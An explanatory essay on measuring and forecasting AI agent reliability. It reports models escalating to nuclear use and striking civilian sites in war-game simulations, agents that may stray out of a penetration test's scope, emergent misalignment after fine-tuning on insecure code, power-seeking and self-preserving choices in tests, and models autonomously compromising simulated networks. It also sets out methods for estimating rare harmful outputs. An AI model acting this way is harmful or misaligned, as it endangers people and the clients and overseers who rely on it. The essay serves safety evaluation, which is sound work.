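The researchers measured outcome consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on each task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half the runs. The manufacturer's agent, which reached the database in 70% of rehearsals, would score only 0.16. Using five runs per task makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, because an agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 by chance rather than 0. Outcome consistency was still low in all the models. This result comes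 from the conference version of the paper, which corrects a calculation error that readers found in the preprint.

Two other measures compare the actions agents took in each run, one by how often each type of action occurred and the other by the order of the actions. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. This may hardly matter in an office task, but in a penetration test, an agent that copies a database before checking whether it is in scope has done something different from one that checks first, even if both take the same actions.

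Rabanser and colleagues define predictability as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They distinguish calibration from discrimination. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every run and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding which runs to check, because it is the same for successes and failures. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and this agent would do no better than chance. An agent with good discrimination could have helped the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, who had to check all of Claude's claimed results.

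Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Over two years, accuracy rose a great deal, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

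These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one agent program, and neither involves breaking into anything. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and the judge. An agent that seems better overall may only be better at the tasks tested, which may have happened in the conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra.

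### Simulated military crises

Armed forces have been testing language models as planners and advisers, and researchers have responded by studying how models behave when they govern simulated countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each govern a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all long superseded, in three scenarios: a neutral one, one after an invasion and one after a cyberattack. They ran each model ten times in each scenario and scored the actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

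All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with an average score per nation of 20.9 in the neutral scenario, 21.9 after the invasion and 17.8 after the cyberattack. Claude 2.0 scored 4.8, 6.7 and 3.4. Someone who had seen only the neutral scenario could have predicted that GPT-3.5 would also be the more aggressive of the two in the other scenarios. An operator can use this stable tendency to choose between models.

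An operator who knew the tendency still couldn't have predicted the next run. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind the jumps. In the neutral scenario, Llama-2-Chat averaged 0.4 nuclear actions per simulation, or four across ten simulations, so at least six of the ten had none. An observer who saw only one of those would have thought the model more restrained than it was.

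*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adapted this design to the choice of targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations of a 14-turn air conflict involving six nations. Ten of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian sites, such as hospitals, or on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as power plants. All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The expected number of civilian deaths per strike, which the benchmark takes from historical cases, rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have underestimated the harm.

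Giving models a fixed menu of actions may hide how much they vary, because very different plans can lead to the same choice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in their own words on a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They drew 20 answers to the same prompt, compared every pair, and repeated this 20 times for each model. A second language model measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 usually means unrelated. Replacing words with synonyms typically produced a score of 0.08, and changing what a text meant produced 0.37. The researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

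No model gave a consistent pair of answers by this standard. In one pair from GPT-4, the first answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and authorising crews to use non-lethal force. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency, but not to the level that rewording alone would produce.

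The researchers then set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. In three of the four OpenAI models, the answers varied about as much as they had with one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.2. GPT-4 varied less than that, and all the models varied less than at the usual temperature of 1. In this experiment, rewording therefore caused less variation than ordinary sampling, although the paper's abstract suggests the reverse. But rewording can still change the answers when the operator has turned sampling off.

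The most recent of these studies shows that a model's tendency can look stable and then reverse. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost every one against the other models, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline. Its highest escalation level per game also rose, from a median of 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

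In two of the deadline games, Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2, citing its record of bluffing and restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating strike. GPT-5.2 had chosen escalation levels of 725 and 950, far above what its open-ended games would have led an observer to expect. Both strikes became all-out war only because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

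Payne's games provide little evidence about variation between identical runs. His seven scenarios and six pairings, which included each model against itself, allowed 42 combinations, but he ran only 21 games. He also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

### What can a game without stakes show?

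All these crises were fictional, so they may show only how models play war games, not how they would behave in an operation. Rivera and colleagues call their results an illustrative proof of concept, and expect that details of their prompts affected the models' behaviour. They told the models that the models' actions would have real-world consequences, but this doesn't make the setting realistic. Payne suggests that Cold War writing in the training data, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have influenced the models in his study.

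The lack of real stakes is a good reason to distrust the absolute figures. Payne's 95% doesn't show that a model advising a real government would recommend nuclear weapons in nearly every crisis. It is a much weaker objection to the experiment with reworded prompts. All 20 versions described the same fictional crisis to the same model, so the lack of real stakes can't explain why the answers differed between versions. The experiment measured sensitivity to rewording that should have made no difference, and real operators also have to put their instructions into words.

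Not all of these results show that models vary arbitrarily. A deadline is a legitimate reason to act differently, so GPT-5.2's reversal shows that its behaviour depends on circumstances, not that it is sensitive to irrelevant details. Two different recommendations may also both be sound. Replacing the countries' names with colours, an irrelevant change, made no significant difference to the consistency of most models. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that answers varied less when they asked about a specific incident than about the crisis as a whole, presumably because fewer responses made sense. A narrow technical task may likewise leave an agent less room to vary than a question of grand strategy.

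The security firm could find out by writing its instructions in 20 different ways and running each version once on the copy of the manufacturer's network. If the agent misreads the contract in one run out of five, the firm has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The firm would almost certainly miss a harmful action that appears only once in thousands of runs.

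## Can new capabilities and dispositions be forecast before they appear?

The security firm would learn something about its current model by writing its instructions in 20 different ways. But providers release new models every few months, and a client who books next year's test wants to know what next year's agent will be able to do and how it will tend to behave. A capability is something a model can do when an operator asks for it, while a disposition is something it tends to do whether or not anyone asks. Researchers have more experience forecasting capabilities, but the quantity they forecast best is of no interest to an attacker.

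### Smooth loss, sudden skills

That quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, developers look up the probability that the model gave it and take the negative logarithm. A token that the model expected with a probability of 90% adds 0.11, and one to which it gave only 10% adds 2.30. The loss is the average over all the tokens. It falls along a smooth curve as developers build larger models and train them on more text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for this curve, known as a scaling law:

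$$L(N, D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the amount of training text, and *e* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. A developer can fit the constants to a few small models and forecast a large model's loss before training it.

Particular skills don't follow the curve as closely. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give the example of three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, a model with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. The loss averages over everything a model might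 write, and addition is a tiny part of that. They warn that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, in which case developers wouldn't find them by studying smaller models.

Surprises come from open-ended input as well as from model size. People can type anything into a model, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone enters a prompt that calls for it. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. An attack skill that seems new may therefore have been present but missed when the model was tested.

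### Are the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their cases shows how a forecaster can go wrong. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers thought its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much training computation.

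Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of 20 tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent. The whole answer is then correct with probability $p^{20}$:

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Whole answers correct |
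|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

On 20-token answers, a model that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy per token makes three fewer mistakes per answer on average, but the share of answers it gets entirely right rises from about 1% to 36%. The jump looks even larger on a small test. With 50 questions, the 80% model is more likely than not to get no answer entirely right, and the tester may conclude that it lacks the skill.

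Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by setting a strict enough scoring threshold. They say the emergent abilities reported in language models may be a product of the analysis, but they don't rule out that such models can have them.

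Wei and colleagues had already conceded that scoring by exact match can disguise gradual progress, but they considered this at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur when a model only has to pick an answer from a list. Schaeffer and colleagues make the good point that a multiple-choice score is all-or-nothing too. When they looked at the probabilities that Google's LaMDA models gave to the options, the jumps disappeared.

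Another finding by Wei and colleagues matters more for forecasting, however. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved steadily in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but the researchers couldn't tell from it at what size the scores would start to rise sharply. A smoother metric helps a forecaster only if someone chose it beforehand, recorded it for several earlier models and knows how to convert it into a success rate. In the example, the success rate is $p^{20}$, so a forecaster who had recorded 70%, 80% and 90% for earlier models would have had a fair chance of predicting the next model's success rate. Finding a smooth metric after the jump is much easier. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench allows so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some will show a jump by chance. By the same logic, some metric will probably look smooth in hindsight.

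Choosing a metric early is harder for attacks. AISI can award partial credit on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, because the attack has 32 known steps. Zero Energy had no planted route, so there was no list of steps to score. The operator may also care more about the all-or-nothing score, because a partial break-in usually does much less harm than a complete one. A jump in complete break-ins is therefore a real jump in danger, even if the skill behind it grew gradually.

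Some jumps in ability remain under better metrics. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review the dispute over these jumps and report that models trained from different random starting points can fall into two groups instead of spreading around one average. When that happens, a developer who repeats the training from a new random starting point can't be sure of getting the same skill.

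### How often a trend holds for one task

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On each of the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

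Even a clean trend can depend on the experiment's set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another comparison, which of two training datasets looked better for a reading test depended on whether researchers measured the loss on web text or program code.

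The data came from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques could overcome some of these difficulties. Their tasks were standard language tests, so the 39% rate may not hold for cyber skills. Still, the result suggests that anyone who extrapolates a single skill should first show that it follows a trend.

More recent work hasn't removed the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a method that uses more information about each model, but still describes reliable prediction on particular tasks as a challenge. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. The same paper cites a more encouraging result: Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss corresponds closely to capability across model sizes and designs, provided the training data stay the same. A developer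 can use this to compare its own models, but an operator who rents models from several companies usually knows neither their loss nor their training data.

### AISI's cyber trend

Operators can instead extrapolate from the results of test attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of self-contained tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given probability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

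In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The difference may sound technical, but it grows quickly for anyone who plans ahead. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every *d* months, it will be $H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$ after *t* months. Starting from 16 minutes, the two estimates lead to these forecasts:

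| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Horizon after one year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Horizon after two years | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Time until the horizon reaches 8 hours | 39 months | 23 months |

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. Less than a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are very few, and AISI has timed human experts on only some of them. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how well the newest models would do on longer tasks. AISI didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

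Two checks supported the February estimate. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks. These checks show that the curve described past models well, but they couldn't show whether the next models would stay on it. AISI itself warns that the curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

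A horizon also depends on how many tokens the operator lets the model use. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without a cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. In its simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve with more. An attacker who can pay for more tokens may therefore already have capabilities that the trend line predicts for a later date.

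AISI kept raising its forecasts throughout 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, both did original security research and built their own tools during the runs, which AISI hadn't seen models do before. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that the institute thinks this research contributed significantly to their success. If so, forecasters had no earlier results from which to extrapolate a skill that mattered to the outcome.

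Progress between two models can also be uneven within a single test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Extrapolating from the easy challenges would have greatly overestimated the gain on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite, so the results don't show how soon a later model might.

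### Planning with a forecast that keeps failing

A wrong forecast hurts some operators more than others. A criminal who expects slow progress misses an opportunity for a few months. He may care more about the price of an attack, which a time horizon doesn't measure. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the median cost of solving Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

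The security firm has more to lose. If it leaves the connection to the supplier's server open because the agent never got through the server's defences in rehearsals, it is relying on the agent's lack of skill to keep it in scope. The next model may have that skill, and so may a newer version of the same model. AISI received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview that completed a simulated network no model had solved before.

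The trend is more useful for deciding when to test again. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, a firm that rehearses once a year would, by the next rehearsal, be using an agent that can handle tasks almost six times as long as at the last one. The firm should therefore repeat the rehearsal whenever the provider changes the model, and cut the connection until the rehearsal is done. It can do this without knowing whether the doubling time is 4.7 months or 3. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. Given AISI's record, this is a reason to prepare for fast progress, but it doesn't show when a given capability will arrive.

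AISI has nevertheless given one rough forecast, that models with open weights, which anyone can download, may reach comparable cyber capabilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. People who download a model can also retrain it, which may change its dispositions as well as its skills.

### Retraining can change more than skills

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on conversations where the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.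 Researchers call this emergent misalignment, although here the new behaviour came from narrow training rather than from a larger model.

Two controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so fine-tuning on code can't be enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code for an educational purpose didn't show it either, so the vulnerabilities alone weren't enough. The remaining explanation is that the insecure code was supplied without an innocent reason.

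One plausible explanation is that the models learned something about the kind of assistant who would do this. Language models are trained on text by and about all sorts of people and can write like many of them. Unexplained sabotage is typical of a malicious or reckless helper, so training on it may make a model more likely to write like such a helper on other subjects too. If so, researchers might be able to see the change in the model's activations, perhaps as a feature that represents this persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the process in its subtitle as an erosion of safety alignment. The two accounts are compatible, but erosion alone doesn't explain the controls, because if any fine-tuning on code wore away the earlier safety training, secure code should have done so too.

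Suppose the security firm downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on records of past break-ins. The experiment gives the firm some reason to worry that the agent will become more inclined to deceive the client or leave scope, as well as better at attacking. This is an inference, because the experiment used vulnerable code rather than attack material, and its harmful results were answers to general questions rather than departures from scope during a penetration test. The educational control offers some reassurance if the records come from authorised tests. Records that include the contract and the client's consent give a legitimate reason for the attack, while a criminal's collection of stolen tools probably doesn't.

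The firm could test this by fine-tuning three copies of the model. The first would learn from the complete records, the second from the same records without any mention of permission, and the third from an equal amount of ordinary system administration. The firm would then compare all three with the original model on break-ins, staying in scope and questions unrelated to security. If only the second copy got worse at staying in scope, removing the mentions of permission would be the likely cause. If the first did too, keeping the contract in the records would not be enough to prevent the decline.

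The comparison would have to include the unrelated questions, even though a firm that wants a better attacker would naturally test only the attacks. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, checking only the models' code would have revealed that it was insecure but missed the change in their other answers. The firm would also have to repeat the comparison whenever it added records, since Berti and colleagues report that even minor contamination of the training data can cause broad misalignment.

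## How can the probability of a rare behaviour be estimated from limited tests?

If one of the firm's fine-tuned copies had learned to delete a client's database in one run out of 5,000, a comparison over a few hundred rehearsals would probably miss it. Researchers have found ways to estimate probabilities this small without observing the behaviour many times.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a behaviour has the same probability *p* in every run and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs pass without it is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

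$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The firm's 1.5% limit from 200 clean rehearsals is 3/200. A thousand clean runs lower the limit to 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million runs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which deals with false alarms by software that detects AI-written text, calculates that a limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs.

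If some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which they would see that few failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which they would see that many or more only 2.5% of the time. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%, so even 10,000 runs estimate a rate of one in a thousand only to within a factor of about two. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rarer, the lower end usually stays at zero unless the sample is very large.

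The 95% describes the method, so if many firms tested their agents this way, at most 5% of them would announce a limit that was too low. A single firm can't conclude that its agent has a 95% chance of being under the limit, because that also depends on how common dangerous agents were to begin with. The firm must also fix the number of runs before it starts, because if it keeps testing until it gets 200 clean runs in a row, it will eventually get them even with a fairly dangerous agent. And if the 200 runs all use variations on the same ten instructions, they are not independent draws from everything a client might ask for.

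How much a clean record proves depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compares two hypotheses: that a model has a given failure rate, and that its rate is only half as high. For a test of 520 prompts, the chances of a clean result are as follows:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Clean result at the higher rate | Clean result at the lower rate | Ratio |
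|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 1.03 |

In the first row, a test with no failures is good evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would typically produce about five. One failure in 520 would still favour the lower rate. In the last row, the model will probably pass whichever hypothesis is true, so a pass is almost no evidence for either, whereas a single failure would be far more informative. Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

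One attempt by a skilled tester can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose the tester can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. But if the tester also succeeded against 90% of safe models, a failed attempt would provide no evidence either way, so a tester's success rate is a poor guide to the value of the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

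### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests send each prompt once and record whether the model refuses. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) argues that a refusal shows only that that one answer was safe. The model may still have a noticeable probability of giving a harmful answer to the same prompt on another try.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 313 harmful requests from a test set called StrongREJECT, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, and made no attempt to disguise them. Five open models with safety training first answered each request once, always taking the most probable token. They then answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. A judge, here a small language model trained for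 the purpose, labelled the answers harmful or harmless. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B may still refuse most of the requests counted in the 74.0% nearly every time, because a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 tries. But testing only a single answer can hide large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 looked about equally safe after one answer, but were almost 50 percentage points apart after repeated tries.

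Counting requests that fail at least once also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to produce harm even if the model always refused. The judge seems to have done better than this on Olmo-3, flagging at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms fall evenly across requests, their rate on Olmo-3's answers can't have been much above one in 50,000. The judge may have made more mistakes on the other models' different answers.

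Low probabilities give little protection against a criminal who wants text and can repeat the request many times. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a usable answer, he has a 63% chance of getting at least one within 1,000 attempts, and he can discard the refusals. A penetration tester whose agent acts on a live network can't discard what it does in a bad run, and so has to worry about the worst of many runs.

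### Sampling from a more dangerous version

It took more than three million answers per model to produce the right-hand column of that table. Angell and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper method from classical statistics, called importance sampling. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves much more often, and then corrects for the alteration by giving each harmful answer less weight. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and $q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the altered version does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate from *k* answers by the altered version is

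$$\hat{P}(\text{harm} \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

The tester can calculate both probabilities, because each is a product of token probabilities that the two versions supply.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000, and the altered version gives it with a probability of 20%. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably not include it, but 500 from the altered version would include it about 100 times. Each of those occurrences counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Together they add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability.

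In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For instance, about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method worked for harmful requests and for ordinary questions where the failure was flattery or an invented fact.

The method can fail badly when harm can occur in more than one way. Suppose the model has two harmful answers, A and B, each with a probability of one in 20,000, so the total is again one in 10,000. The altered version gives A 20% of the time but B only once in a million. A sample of 500 answers will almost certainly not include B, and the tester will estimate the risk at about one in 20,000, half the true value. If B does appear, its weight is 50, and the estimate jumps to about 10%, a thousand times too high. The average over very many repetitions would be correct,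 but nearly every individual estimate would be too low and the few others far too high.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage, because the altered version gives too little probability to some routes by which the original can fail. A tester can't rule it out by checking that the weights look reasonable. In the example, 100 A answers with identical small weights would look like an excellent sample even if they missed another route.

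Yang and colleagues tested their own variant on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they had estimated independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest group, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the work of preparing the altered version. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were off by no more than 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 16. An estimate that rough can still help someone who doesn't know whether the risk is one in a million or one in a billion. But the models were small, and the events in that group were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens.

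Both methods need access to the inside of the model, so the security firm could use them on an open model but not on one that it rents. They also estimate the risk of one prompt at a time, which may reveal little about the next prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the versions with high estimates produced harmful answers much sooner.

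### Forecasting the worst prompt

An operator who sends a model 100,000 prompts would like to know the risk from the worst one, which may not resemble anything in a test of 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast that risk. The method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a model produces a given behaviour when it answers a particular prompt once. A test in which every answer was harmless is still informative, because some prompts had a higher probability of producing a harmful answer than others.

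The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, and 50% has 0.37. Now let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a straight line among the highest scores:

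$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they look for the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, which means setting *S* to 1/*n*. The logarithm of 1/*n* is −ln *n*, so

$$-\ln n = a\psi_n + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

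The last line of the derivation in the paper has a minus sign in front of *b*, apparently a slip. Reversing the original conversion turns the score back into a probability:

$$p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose the security firm tests 1,000 prompts, the worst has a one-in-a-million chance of making the model do something harmful, and the line has a slope of −5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds ln(10)/5, or 0.46, to the highest score:

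| Prompts | Highest score | Probability of harm from the worst prompt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | −2.17 | 0.016% |
| 100,000 | −1.70 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.24 | 3% |

The probability grows about 31,000-fold while the number of prompts grows 1,000-fold. The forecast is also sensitive to the slope, which depends on only ten points. With a slope of −4 the last figure would be 9%, and with −8 it would be 0.3%.

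A low worst-case probability doesn't guarantee a low overall risk. If each of 100,000 prompts had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one would be 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall risk, and found that it could be high even when no single prompt was especially dangerous.

In the main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and versions of them without safety training, they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed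 the scores followed a normal distribution.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, which is much larger than one might expect from the 72%. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the difference might not matter to a firm with 500 clients a year.

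To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. Their worst-case forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5. They also forecast whether a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. This test is closer to the firm's concern about an agent that strays without being asked to, but picking an option from a list is very different from acting on a network.

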